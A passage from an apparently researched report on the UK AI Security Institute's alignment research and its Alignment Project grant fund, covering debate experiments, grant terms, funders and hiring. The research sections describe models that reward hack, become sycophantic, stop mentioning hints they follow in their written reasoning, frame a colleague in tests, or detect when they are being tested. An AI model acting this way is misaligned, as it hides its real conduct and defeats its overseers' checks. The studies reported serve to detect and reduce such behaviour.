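| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.8% | 91.3% |
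| GPT-4o, debate | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Of these changes, only the improvements for people in debate and for GPT-5.2, and the fall for Gemma, are statistically significant. The experiments with people had 507 participants, but the percentages for the main debate condition suggest a group of only 92, of whom 38 answered correctly before the debate and 53 after it. Although the improvement is significant, a score of 57.6 per cent in a group this small could still come from guessing. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve.

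Other conditions in the study bear on questions the Alignment Project had put to psychologists, such as whether to pool several judges' opinions and whether to let judges talk first. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts by vote, debate raised accuracy from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent, or from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent when votes were weighted by confidence. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy. Verdicts given with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 61.3 per cent for all verdicts, but they made up little more than a quarter of the total. A developer could train only on these confident verdicts.

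The debaters in this experiment were instructed to argue a side but had not been trained to win. The results show that non-experts can learn something from watching two AI systems argue, but not how people would fare against systems that had been trained by debating in front of human judges.

### Debate with AI judges

A model would do most of the judging in any large training run, and early results with AI judges were mixed. In 2024, Khan and others found that debate helped a weaker AI judge when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see. That same year, Kenton and others at Google DeepMind found much less benefit when the judge had the same information as the debaters. So some of the earlier success probably came from the debaters passing on evidence rather than from the judge checking their claims better.

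Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a judge that can see everything. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one AI proposes a solution and argues for it, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is right. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, and could check every answer automatically. For comparison, they ran the same procedure without the critic. Their score weights recognising right and wrong answers equally, so a judge that approves everything does badly.

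Debate helped in three of the five pairings of debater and judge. On programming, the score rose by 14.0 points when Qwen3.5-122B debated and Qwen3.5-35B judged, or by 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. On the puzzles, it rose by 14.0 points when Gemini 3.1 Pro debated and Gemini 3 Flash judged, and by 15.7 points when Claude Opus 4.6 debated and Opus 4.5 judged. With two weaker pairs of open models, the changes were 1.4 and −0.2 points, neither distinguishable from zero.

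In the successful pairings, the critic mainly reduced how often the judge approved wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points. The judges rejected right answers hardly more often than before. Approving fewer wrong answers is the more useful improvement for training, because a judge that approves wrong answers trains the model to produce them.

Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings, where the judges checked much less once a critic had spoken and treated the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarise. With only five pairings, this is more a plausible hypothesis than an established rule.

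If this is right, it is partly good news for overseeing stronger models, because a superhuman critic would easily meet the first condition with a human judge. But the second condition becomes harder to meet as the work gets more difficult. If a critic says that a certain input will break a program, the judge can run the program on that input, but there is no such quick check for a research plan.

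The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues depends on debate supplying a reward that people can trust, and Elasky and colleagues describe their experiment as testing a narrow part of that. The experiment leaves out most of what theorists have worked on since the sketch. Both 2026 experiments used simple formats, although UK AISI had asked experimenters in 2025 to try newer protocols such as prover-estimator debate. Neither tested whether arguments are stable in practice.

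The AI judges in the study by Carro and colleagues did worse than one would expect from the title of Elasky and colleagues' paper. But these judges already knew most of the answers, so debate could add little. To make them more like the human judges, the researchers instructed some of them to hold a false belief about the topic. Debate then lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy slightly, from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent, and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent. These results are hard to interpret, because a model that sticks to the false belief may just be following its instructions.

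All these experiments use debate to judge answers, but the 2018 proposal was to train models with it, and the evidence on training is newer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), by Kenton and others, compares debate with ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings. Carro and colleagues credit it with the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. They also cite work by Wells and others, in which training through debate improved mathematical reasoning but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

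### Do longer exchanges lose accuracy?

Irving told 80,000 Hours that models' debates fall apart after a few turns. This claim is important to his case for theory, but he gave no figures for it. UK AISI had been more cautious in 2025, when it said, citing the 2024 studies, that researchers had found it hard to show any benefit from debate beyond two turns, even with the most capable models.

Elasky and colleagues' results support the cautious version. When they removed the rebuttals and gave the judge only the solution and the critic's opening statement, the judge did just as well, so the later speeches wasted computing power but did no measurable harm. Carro and colleagues kept all their debates the same length, so their results can't show whether longer or shorter debates would have been better.

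There is some evidence that accuracy falls when AI judges discuss a case among themselves, which is a different procedure. Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate and then agree on a verdict, and accuracy dropped from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent during the discussion. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small language models as judges, no group discussion did better than the group's strongest member alone. But when Carro and colleagues used panels of seven judges drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. The copies of a single model had mostly gone along with the majority, and they gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones. Conformity therefore seems a more likely cause of their drop in accuracy than the number of turns.

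The experiments support Irving's claim that current models gain little from a long exchange, but not his stronger claim that accuracy decays. They still support his conclusion. In the study by Carro and colleagues, each debater has 300 words in total, which leaves little room for a long argument with a hidden flaw. If obfuscated arguments are a danger mainly in long debates between very capable models, experiments like these would not reveal the danger.

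### Training a flawed model to agree with itself

The institute has also worked on training problems that arise whether or not developers use debate. One concerns consistency training, in which a model learns to give matching answers to related questions, or to the same question in different forms. This doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so UK AISI lists it as a possible form of scalable oversight. In 2025 the Alignment Project asked whether the method could correct a model that starts out misaligned, and warned that some versions might make the problem worse.

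Both turned out to be possible. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026), two researchers at the institute, started from seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They made 108 versions with four kinds of flaw. Some cheated on tasks, some were sycophantic and confirmed a user's wrong arithmetic, some behaved badly in general after training on narrow examples such as reckless financial advice, and some relied on misleading patterns in data. Africa and Mani then applied seven consistency methods in 602 runs.

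Five of the methods retrain the model on answers that it has selected, scored or revised. These methods reduced cheating in 63 per cent of runs and general bad behaviour in 72 per cent, but they reduced sycophancy in only 25 per cent and usually made it worse. They had no systematic effect on the misleading patterns. The most powerful method trains the model to have the same internal activity with and without a misleading cue. It reduced cheating in all 20 runs, by an average of 55 percentage points, but increased sycophancy by an average of 19 points.

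Africa and Mani think the results differ because one flaw is more consistent than the other. A cheating model tries many different tricks, so pressure to be consistent disrupts the habit, but a sycophantic model praises and agrees in the same way every time, so the pressure reinforces it. A control experiment complicates this account, because retraining a model on a single answer of its own, without any selection, reduced cheating about as often as the consistency methods did and did not affect sycophancy. Much of the benefit may therefore come from retraining itself, and the harm from selecting and revising answers.

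Consistency training may cause problems in stronger models. In a few exploratory runs with 70-billion-parameter models, it removed general bad behaviour completely but increased cheating, the opposite of its effect on smaller models. Africa and Mani also expect secret scheming to be a coherent flaw, like sycophancy, though they didn't test this. If they are right, consistency training would strengthen the flaw that people most want to remove. However, Llama models that had already been through ordinary training on human feedback became no more sycophantic on average, while the raw versions got about 20 points worse.

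Africa and Mani's paper, which the institute's website lists under alignment, is the closest of these studies to the contest the Alignment Team had proposed. A real contest would be harder because a hostile group would design its flaws to survive treatment. Africa and Mani used published recipes to create theirs, and they knew what the flaws were when they chose the treatments.

### Reasons that go missing

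Africa, who has since moved to Resolution, also supervised a study of how consistency training affects a model's written reasoning. Developers and overseers read this reasoning for signs of trouble, so it is a problem if training makes it less informative. The study's other authors worked outside the institute, which supplied some of the computing power.

Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) explain the problem in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*. Suppose a multiple-choice question comes with a note that someone else favours option B, which is wrong. In one standard method, the model first answers the question without the note, then learns to write the same response when the note is present. Because the original response doesn't mention the note, the model may learn not to mention it even when it still follows the note.

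They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT OSS 20B with this method on one type of misleading hint, then tested them with six types on very hard exam questions. When adding a hint had switched the answer to the hinted option, both models' reasoning mentioned the hint much less often than before training, including for types of hint that the training had not covered. The reasoning remained as readable as before.

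The gentler method that Imran and colleagues propose controls only how often the model follows the hint. The model answers each question 128 times with the hint and 128 times without it. If it picks the hinted option in 40 per cent of answers with the hint and 5 per cent without, training should bring the first figure down to the second. Each answer with the hint earns a reward of

−(p − p₀)(T − p),

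where p is 0.40, p₀ is 0.05, and T is 1 if the answer follows the hint and 0 if it doesn't. An answer that follows the hint gets −0.21, and one that ignores it gets +0.14. The reward shrinks to nothing as the two rates meet, and it doesn't depend on what the model writes about the hint.

This method reduced hint-following on new types of hint as much as the standard method did in Llama, and more in GPT OSS. Neither model became significantly less likely to mention these hints, but GPT OSS mentioned the hint used in its training less often, so the method doesn't remove the problem entirely. It needs only 64 questions, compared with about 2,000 for the standard method, but each question takes 256 sampled answers, more than 16,000 in all.

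Chance could explain part of the standard method's apparent concealment. Without a hint, the models got fewer than one in five of these questions right, so they were often guessing and would sometimes land on the hinted option by luck. If a method removes the hint's real influence, the remaining switches to the hinted option are mostly lucky, and the model has no influence to mention. But on Llama, the gentler method reduced hint-following just as much for new hints without the drop in mentions, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Imran and colleagues tested only two fairly small models, and more capable ones may follow hints in subtler ways than picking an option in an exam.

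### Does cheating spread?

Another team at the institute, Model Transparency, studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. Anthropic had reported in 2025 that models that learned reward hacking on its programming tasks also misbehaved in unrelated situations. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the effect was strong and appeared on all of Anthropic's tests, including tests of sabotage. But outsiders could not examine Claude or the company's training tasks.

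Golechha, Black and Bloom therefore rebuilt the experiment with open models and published their code. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they trained two Olmo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, on programming problems with three deliberate loopholes, one of which let a program pass by quitting before the tests ran. In one version, the models were told about the loopholes in their instructions and asked not to use them. In another, the instructions didn't mention the loopholes, but the models had first trained on about 70,000 invented articles and papers that described them.

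All four models learned to cheat in the first version under most training settings. In the second, only the two Olmo models did, not the two GPT-OSS models. Misbehaviour beyond cheating varied much more. The worst model in the second version, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo, misbehaved in an average of 12.8 per cent of cases across six tests. Its rate was 65 per cent on a test of whether it would frame a colleague, and averaged about 2.4 per cent on the other five. It also became slightly more likely to misbehave when the researchers trained it without any loopholes, so cheating may not explain all of the rise. The evidence for a link with cheating is clearer for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo, which misbehaved less overall but significantly more than its own comparison model.

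They also found an effect that Anthropic had not described, which came from a penalty developers often add during training to keep a model close to its original behaviour. When the penalty was high, the larger Olmo still cheated, but its written reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem. As in the work by Imran and colleagues, a common training technique made the reasoning a worse guide to what the model was doing.

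The results neither confirm nor refute Anthropic's finding for the most capable models. Golechha and colleagues tested no model with more than 120 billion parameters, and their training differed from Anthropic's in ways that outsiders can't fully know. They suggest that larger models, or loopholes that are harder to memorise, might produce more consistent misbehaviour. But models that cheated at similar rates differed widely in their other behaviour, which is a reason not to assume that a model that cheats on tests will misbehave everywhere else.

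## Did the grants bring academics into alignment research?

The Alignment Team's plan depended on specialists from other fields, and in 2025 it got the money to pay them. The Alignment Project opened on 30 July with more than £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In the call for applications, the UK government's *The Alignment Project*, officials welcomed both experts in alignment and people who were "just beginning to explore" it. They wrote that solving the problem would take researchers from many fields who might never have considered it.

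There is still little evidence on whether the grants changed what scientists work on, which is harder to determine than the number of applications and grants.

### What the fund offered

Nine organisations joined AISI at the launch, including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), two British public research funders, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, and the companies Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and private investors offered venture capital. Universities and non-profits would receive grants, while a company might have to give investors equity.

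The British fund was large for the field. It started with about $20 million, though this was a single sum and not an annual budget. In the previous year, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the field's largest philanthropic funder, had paid for about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

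AISI had run smaller grant schemes before the Alignment Project. Its first, the Systemic Safety Grants, funded 20 projects on making society more resilient to AI risks, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. In March 2025 AISI opened the Challenge Fund, which offered universities and non-profits £50,000 to £200,000 per project for research on subjects such as AI misuse and cyberattacks. The Alignment Project kept the £50,000 minimum, raised the usual maximum to £1 million and let companies apply.

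The two funds also differ in what they ask of applicants. The Challenge Fund wanted research that would not happen without its money. The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* gives five criteria for the Alignment Project: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability (whether anyone can use the results) and the team's ability to deliver. The criteria don't include whether the applicant would have done the work anyway, which is odd for a fund meant to change what people work on.

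The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) sets out the grant terms. A grant covers all eligible costs, and the fund normally pays monthly in arrears once the researchers have reported on their milestones. Most projects should last 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months if AISI pays for them directly. A grant can pay for a doctoral student's work on the project but not for a whole four-year doctorate. If the lead researcher moves to another university, the agreement ends.

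These terms suit a team that is ready to start. During an online briefing in August, one applicant pointed out that projects were due to begin within about two weeks of the funding decision, which left no time to hire anyone. AISI answered that applicants could build recruitment into their timetable and it wouldn't reject a strong proposal just because the team still had to hire.

### Eight hundred applications in six weeks

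Applicants had until 10 September to send a short expression of interest with a rough budget. AISI then assigned each shortlisted applicant a researcher, called a research sponsor, who helped improve the research plan and budget before the full proposal was due on 15 October. Sponsors did not sit on the panel that assessed the full proposals, because they might have argued for the applicants they had helped. A selection board made the final decisions.

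AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The 60 projects are in 8 countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

About one applicant in eight reached the shortlist, and about 59 per cent of shortlisted applicants received a grant. The overall success rate was at most 7.5 per cent. Most rejections therefore came at the shortlisting stage, when reviewers had the least material and the least time. AISI had planned to announce the shortlist a week after the deadline. If it did, its reviewers assessed more than a hundred applications a day. Proposals from unfamiliar fields are probably the easiest to misjudge at that speed.

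About 700 applicants missed the shortlist, and none received individual feedback. That is normal for a popular grant scheme, and writing to each of them would have taken the team weeks. But many of them had tried to describe their own subject as alignment research, some perhaps for the first time, and a few lines on where they had gone wrong might have kept them interested.

The number of applications shows that interest was wide. Institutions sent fewer than two each on average, so a few AI safety centres can't have written most of them. The number is weaker evidence of commitment, because an expression of interest takes little work and the chance of £1 million is a strong reason to submit one.

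The fund was meant much more for established scientists who were new to alignment than for people who were new to research. When someone asked whether career changers with little research experience could apply, AISI replied that it would judge each case separately but was less likely to approve applicants without evidence of successful work in the field. Doctoral students could take part but could not lead a project unless their university employed them.

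### Paying for the shortlist

In November 2025, the team had more good proposals than it could fund. Irving (2025) wrote on social media that he and the Alignment Team had reviewed all the applications and found about 100 "very promising", which left a funding gap of £13–17 million. If he was counting from the original £15 million, the team needed £28–32 million to fund them all.

On 20 February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in India, British ministers announced that OpenAI, Microsoft and others had joined the coalition, raising its total funding by £12 million to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the new money. The other new partners included the Australian government's AI Safety Institute and several philanthropic and venture funds. OpenAI said its grant would let the fund support more already vetted projects in the current round.

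The fund therefore had between 84 and 96 per cent of the money Irving wanted, but supported only 59 per cent of the shortlist. A lack of money can't fully explain the difference. The final panel probably turned down some proposals on their merits, or the successful ones cost more than average.

Dividing £27 million by 60 gives a mean grant of roughly £450,000, but the total may include computing credits. If it includes the full £5 million from AWS, the average in cash is about £370,000. Grant sizes also vary widely. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian projects that each receive 165,000 Canadian dollars (around £90,000) for one year, with a possible second year.

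In February, the government and AISI both described the £27 million as available. AISI's home page for the fund, *The Alignment Project*, now describes the money as awarded to "over 60 projects". If that is accurate, the first round used the whole fund, and any second round would have needed new money. AISI had planned a second round for summer 2026 but now considers a similar programme unlikely this year.

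### Company money and independence

AI companies have a stake in what alignment researchers find, because evidence about whether a company's training methods are safe could delay its products or help sell them. A critic may reasonably ask whether a fund with money from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon will support research that causes these companies trouble.

OpenAI had little chance to influence the first round. AISI wrote the research questions in 2025, and experts had reviewed the proposals before OpenAI announced its grant. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, helps administer the money. Anthropic and AWS had joined at the launch, so the timing did less to limit their influence.

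OpenAI says its grant does not influence selection, but the fund's rules let each partner review and score applications by its own criteria. Partners other than the British government may also set their own terms. The AI Security Institute said it would decide any restrictions on publishing results case by case, depending on the source of funding and the type of project. It expected projects backed by venture capital to raise more concerns about commercial secrets. None of this shows that a company has blocked a project or a paper, but a reader of a funded paper would need to know which partner had paid for it and on what terms.

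Researchers keep the intellectual property they develop, but the Alignment Project receives a free, worldwide licence to use it, which it may extend to others. This should help if the aim is to get academic ideas into AI companies, but it will worry people who think companies use safety research mainly to build more powerful systems.

Some of the advisers have ties to possible beneficiaries. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, sits on the advisory board, and one of the grants went to LawZero, the non-profit he founded. Sydney Levine, another adviser, works at Google DeepMind, and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University was on OpenAI's board when the fund launched. The Alignment Project says its advisers guide its direction and research focus, which is different from choosing projects. AISI said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage of selection,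 but it did not explain in its announcement of the grants how it handled LawZero's application. In a field this small, a rule against all such ties would exclude many of the people best able to judge the work, but AISI could easily publish a list of who stood aside from which decision.

The projects show little sign of company influence. One, at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, studies models that behave well because they detect that they are being tested. Its results could cast doubt on the evidence companies use to show that their models are safe. The British government department that runs AISI pays for the project, and the researchers plan to release the results openly.

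At the average grant size, OpenAI's contribution would pay for about 12 projects. For the first round, that benefit seems to outweigh the small influence the company could have had, as long as AISI discloses who pays for what.

### Ten of the sixty projects

AISI described three projects to illustrate the range, and some of the researchers' own institutions described others. Ten of them are listed below.

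| Lead researchers | Main field | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero | AI safety | An AI system with one part that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them |
| Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping, ELLIS Institute | AI safety | Models that can tell when someone is testing them |
| Dirk Bergemann, Yale, and Stephen Morris, MIT | Economics | Rules, incentives and memory for AI systems |
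| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, Stanford | Physics | Making the outcome of training more predictable |
| Yonatan Kahn, Toronto | Physics | Simulated particle physics data for studying how models learn |
| John Duchi, Stanford | Statistics | The data an AI system needs to reflect people's honest preferences |
| Linglong Kong, Alberta | Statistics | Whether further training can correct resistant bad behaviour |
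| Bei Jiang, Alberta | Statistics | Estimating the frequency of very rare failures |
| Ben Van Roy, Stanford | Decision-making and machine learning | A mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerous system |
| Zhijing Jin, Toronto | Computer science | Safety guarantees from game theory for groups of AI systems |

Jiang's project, for example, addresses a problem in alignment research that statisticians already know. Suppose a model fails dangerously once in a million uses. Someone who tests it 10,000 times has a 99 per cent chance of seeing no failure. To be 95 per cent confident that a model's failure rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million tests without a failure. Statisticians who study floods or insurance losses must also estimate the frequency of events that rarely appear in their records. According to Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, Jiang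 plans to apply tools from fields like these to language models, where researchers seldom use them.

The last claim of the debate sketch depends on estimates of this kind, but statistical tools for rare events usually rely on some connection between mild cases and severe ones. For example, frequent near-floods suggest that a river will probably flood one day. A model that behaves perfectly until it detects a chance to escape may produce no mild cases from which to estimate the risk.

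Kong, also in Alberta, will study whether training can correct a model after its release. A model may learn to take shortcuts, or appear to follow its instructions while pursuing something else. Developers can train it further on new examples, but they may have few examples, and the bad behaviour may come back. Brooks says the aim is to find out whether such training is a trustworthy safety mechanism or whether developers need something more fundamental. A finding that it isn't trustworthy would undermine the debate sketch's claim about continued training.

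Bergemann and Morris work on mechanism design and information design, the branches of economics that study how rules, incentives and information affect behaviour. For example, an economist might design an auction in which bidders do best by revealing what an item is worth to them. AISI says that Bergemann, Morris and their colleagues will model how an AI system adapts to a user's preferences over time and what trade-offs this creates. They will also study "memory design", in which a developer decides what an AI system remembers. This has no close equivalent in human institutions, since an employer can't make a worker forget a meeting.

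That choice matters for safety. A system that remembers its past tasks can learn from them, which makes it more useful. But the debate sketch isolates runs from one another, in effect forcing the system to forget, so that it can't save its errors for one run. A theory of memory design might show how much usefulness a developer gives up for that protection, and whether partial forgetting would be enough.

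Silverstein and Ganguli's project is about optimisers, the procedures that adjust a neural network's parameters during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but nobody can predict which of many possible solutions they will find. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca had developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent. It is modelled on the physics of a moving object that loses no energy, and its path follows a known probability distribution, so researchers should be better able to predict where training will end.

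The grant will pay to test the method on larger models. Silverstein and Ganguli will also study whether they can use the added predictability to steer training towards complex, aligned solutions rather than simpler, misaligned ones. This work is only distantly related to overseeing an AI system's answers, but it is relevant to whether training would ever reach the honest equilibrium that debate theorists describe.

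The project at the ELLIS Institute will pay five researchers to work full time for two years on models' ability to tell when they are being tested. If a model can do this, its good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how it will act in use. The team plans to measure this ability, train models that have it for use in experiments, and look for ways to reduce it.

LawZero is building a system it calls Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, meaning it should not pursue goals of its own. Another component tracks the source and reliability of web data to help the system separate facts from opinions. Unlike a debater, the checker gains nothing by misleading people, but it could still miss a flaw buried in a long argument.

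The two other Stanford projects also deal with basic questions. According to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, Van Roy wants a general mathematical model of how a training process can produce a system that poses a catastrophic risk. Duchi, with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari, will study what data AI agents need in order to reflect people's honest preferences.

### Newcomers and oversight research

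The leaders of six of these ten projects work mainly in economics, physics or statistics. The leaders of two others already worked on AI safety. Van Roy and Jin are harder to classify because both study subjects close to alignment. So the fund did attract established researchers from outside the field, some of them very prominent.

These figures can't be extended to all 60 projects. AISI chose its three examples to show variety, and universities are more likely to publicise grants to well-known professors. A researcher's main field is also a poor guide to what they have published. A statistician may have written several papers on learning from human preferences before applying, in which case the grant supported an existing interest.

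None of the ten descriptions mentions debate, and only LawZero's project is clearly about scalable oversight. Duchi's is borderline, because it deals with the quality of human feedback but perhaps not with tasks beyond human judgement. The others would supply parts of a safety argument or study how training works.

This fits what the team said it wanted, though it may disappoint anyone who expected the government to fund the debate research that Irving had started at OpenAI. UK AISI invited projects on preventing AI systems from carrying out harmful actions they attempt and on designing systems that do not attempt them, including projects outside its own list of problems. The fund therefore covers alignment research broadly, and proposals on debate compete with proposals on other approaches.

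Some of the advisers seem to have expected more theory. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, and Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University, endorsed the fund because it sought provable guarantees. Jin's project aims for them, and Van Roy's might lead to some. Jiang, Kong and the Tübingen team will mainly produce measurements and statistical estimates, which prove less but are more likely to be useful soon.

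### The London conference

AISI also brought outsiders and alignment researchers together in person at an Alignment Conference in London, which it held with FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, at the end of October 2025. Irving wrote afterwards that the organisers had wanted a mix of experienced people and newcomers to discuss new approaches in detail, and that he hoped the event had created some new "research bets". Full proposals for the first grant round had been due two weeks earlier, so the conference came too late to attract applicants to that round, though it could still help existing applicants find collaborators.

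In his opening talk, Irving argued that a few good ideas from outside might change the field. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* records his estimate that people had spent only a few thousand person-years on alignment research, most of them on a handful of approaches. In a field this young, a complexity theorist or an economist may see something that everyone else has missed, because thousands of clever people haven't already tried the obvious ideas, as they have in mature subjects.

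Irving took his examples from theoretical computer science. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, rests on a few ideas, such as that some operations are easy to perform but hard to reverse. The task looked impossible until someone had these ideas. Irving thought alignment might have a similar turning point, or that a new framing of the problem might show that many popular approaches can't work.

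Newcomers need problems they can start on. Irving said that researchers want well-posed questions, but alignment still has vague concepts and unsettled definitions. He therefore asked for more "spherical cows", the physicists' term for deliberately oversimplified models. A theorist can prove a result about the simple model and then check whether it holds in a real system. He also warned against assuming that large-scale training is too messy for theory. For example, AI companies try to automate human feedback, but their researchers still check samples of the data and the results, so human bias remains a problem that cognitive scientists can study.

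Irving did not expect one idea to be enough. Debate and similar methods judge a system by its outputs, and a system could satisfy them by learning a shortcut that fails elsewhere. Methods that examine a network's internal workings might catch this, but they need someone to specify which behaviour is good. He wanted the Alignment Project to connect people working on such different approaches.

The history he used is selective, since people remember the problems that a single idea solved and forget those that no outsider could solve. Cryptographers could also say exactly what they wanted before they knew how to get it, which alignment researchers often can't do. An economist who joins for a year may spend most of it finding out that researchers don't agree on which question to answer.

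The best support for his argument so far comes from the theory of debate. The university theorists who corrected the team's main theorem had a precise mathematical problem to work on, which suggests that outsiders can contribute quickly once someone has stated the problem well. This is weaker evidence about areas where no one has done that yet.

### How much money does it take to change a scientist's direction?

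In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers used data from the US National Institutes of Health to study whether grants can change what scientists work on. The agency lets scientists propose their own topics for most of its grants but sets aside some money for topics it chooses. Myers compared how scientists responded to these targeted offers and estimated that persuading a scientist to move even slightly away from their usual work takes a substantial amount of money. But he also found that the extra cost may be worth paying, because targeted grants can attract more productive scientists.

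Medical researchers who move from one disease to another already share a vocabulary, and often a laboratory, with researchers in their new area. A particle physicist who takes up alignment makes a bigger change. Based on Myers's evidence, a £450,000 grant would probably shift a researcher's direction only slightly in most cases, and a £90,000 grant would shift it less.

The Alignment Team brings its problems closer to academics' existing work by restating them in the language of other fields, and the ten projects follow this pattern closely. Silverstein is testing an optimiser she helped develop before the grant. Kahn will generate data from simulated particle physics, so he will know the true values behind the data and can check whether a model has learned them. Jiang and Kong are bringing statistical methods to AI. In each case, the research question was adapted to the scientist's field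 at least as much as the scientist adapted to alignment research.

This makes it easy for good people to start, which probably explains how the fund could attract so many in six weeks. But it also makes it easy for them to leave. A physicist who has spent a year testing a physics-inspired method on neural networks can go back to physics without losing much.

Some of the fund's terms also make a lasting change less likely. Grants last 6 to 24 months, so researchers who spend part of that time learning a new field have little left to use what they learned. AISI generally does not allow spending on training and development, because it expects teams to already have the skills for their project. This is reasonable for a government that wants results for its money, but it excludes one of the costs most likely to arise for the newcomers the fund hopes to bring in. AISI partly makes up for this by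 having its own researchers advise grantees.

How each project spends its money may matter more than the total. A professor with a grant of 165,000 Canadian dollars might hire one or two junior researchers for a year and keep working on several other subjects. The Tübingen grant pays for five people to work only on the project for two years. Junior researchers have also spent less time on their old subjects, so a grant may change their careers more than their professor's.

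It is too early to judge by published results. Projects that began soon after the February announcement and last 6 to 24 months would finish between late summer 2026 and early 2028. Of the projects described above, the one in Tübingen has a two-year grant, and the Canadian ones have at least a year. A paper that appears in the first few months may also be based mostly on work the researchers did before they applied.

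AISI could still learn a good deal from this round by comparing the 60 funded applicants with the 41 who were shortlisted but received no grant. Those 41 had also impressed the reviewers, worked with a research sponsor and written a full proposal. If they publish as much alignment research as the funded applicants, the money changed little, and the invitation or the sponsor's help may have mattered more. If most of them return to their old subjects while the funded researchers stay in alignment, the grants probably made the difference. The comparison would be imperfect, since the panel presumably chose the stronger proposals and some unsuccessful applicants may have found money elsewhere. It would be fairest among the proposals closest to the cut-off, which only AISI can identify.

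## Does the institute train oversight researchers, and does the field still need them?

A grant pays for a researcher's time, but someone has to teach them which problems matter and why earlier attempts failed. The institute can do this by employing junior researchers under senior ones, advising the people it funds, and writing papers with others. The papers are the easiest to check because they list names and dates, while advice usually leaves no public record.

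### Junior staff and the people who supervise them

In 2025 the Alignment Team advertised for a research manager, with a deadline of 15 June. AISI promised the new manager mentoring from the team's lead and from research directors such as Irving and Yarin Gal, a machine learning researcher from Oxford. The manager would coach the team's theorists and machine learning scientists. Staff had paper-reading groups and kept Friday afternoons for learning.

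AISI wanted someone who had already managed and coached a strong team, and it finds such people hard to hire. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the institute hires talented junior researchers much more easily than senior ones, and that the juniors "sometimes can benefit from more experienced advice". In *Reflections on AISI*, he had assured people early in their careers that world-class research leaders would mentor them, and in the next paragraph he invited experienced research directors to do his job. Both statements can be true if the institute has excellent leaders but too few of them.

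Hiring more junior researchers makes the shortage worse. If a research director can spend eight hours a week on alignment, roughly what Irving's own division of his time implies for his last months, four junior researchers would get two hours each and eight would get one. They can check each other's code and proofs, but it is much harder for them to tell when a project isn't worth doing, because that judgement comes from having seen many projects fail. Few people have seen a debate protocol fail, and several of those who have, such as Beth Barnes, now do other work. Without advice from someone with that experience, a junior researcher may well choose an experiment that will give a clear result in three months over a definition that might take a year and come to nothing.

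Job advertisements for two other teams show what the institute asks of less experienced applicants. Its *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist* is for a red team that looks for misaligned behaviour in the newest models, and its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* is for the Model Transparency team, which Irving advised.

| Post | Deadline | Experience | Advertised pay |
|---|---|---|---|
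| Research manager, Alignment Team | 15 June 2025 | Management and coaching of a strong research or engineering team | £105,000–£145,000 |
| Researcher or engineer, Alignment Red Team | 31 March 2026 | One substantial AI safety project and at least a year of professional programming | £65,000–£145,000, from junior to principal level |
| Researcher or engineer, Model Transparency | 7 June 2026 | A record of relevant, high-quality work | £85,000–£95,000 expected, or up to £115,000 for exceptional candidates |

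Even the junior posts are for people who have finished a serious piece of research. For research scientist posts, the Model Transparency team counts earlier training in a programme such as MATS in an applicant's favour. The institute therefore relies on other organisations to give researchers their first training, then develops them further. The red team offers recruits five days a year and a stipend for learning, money for conferences, and the chance to "own important problems early". Early responsibility will appeal to ambitious young researchers, but junior staff also get it when a team has few senior people.

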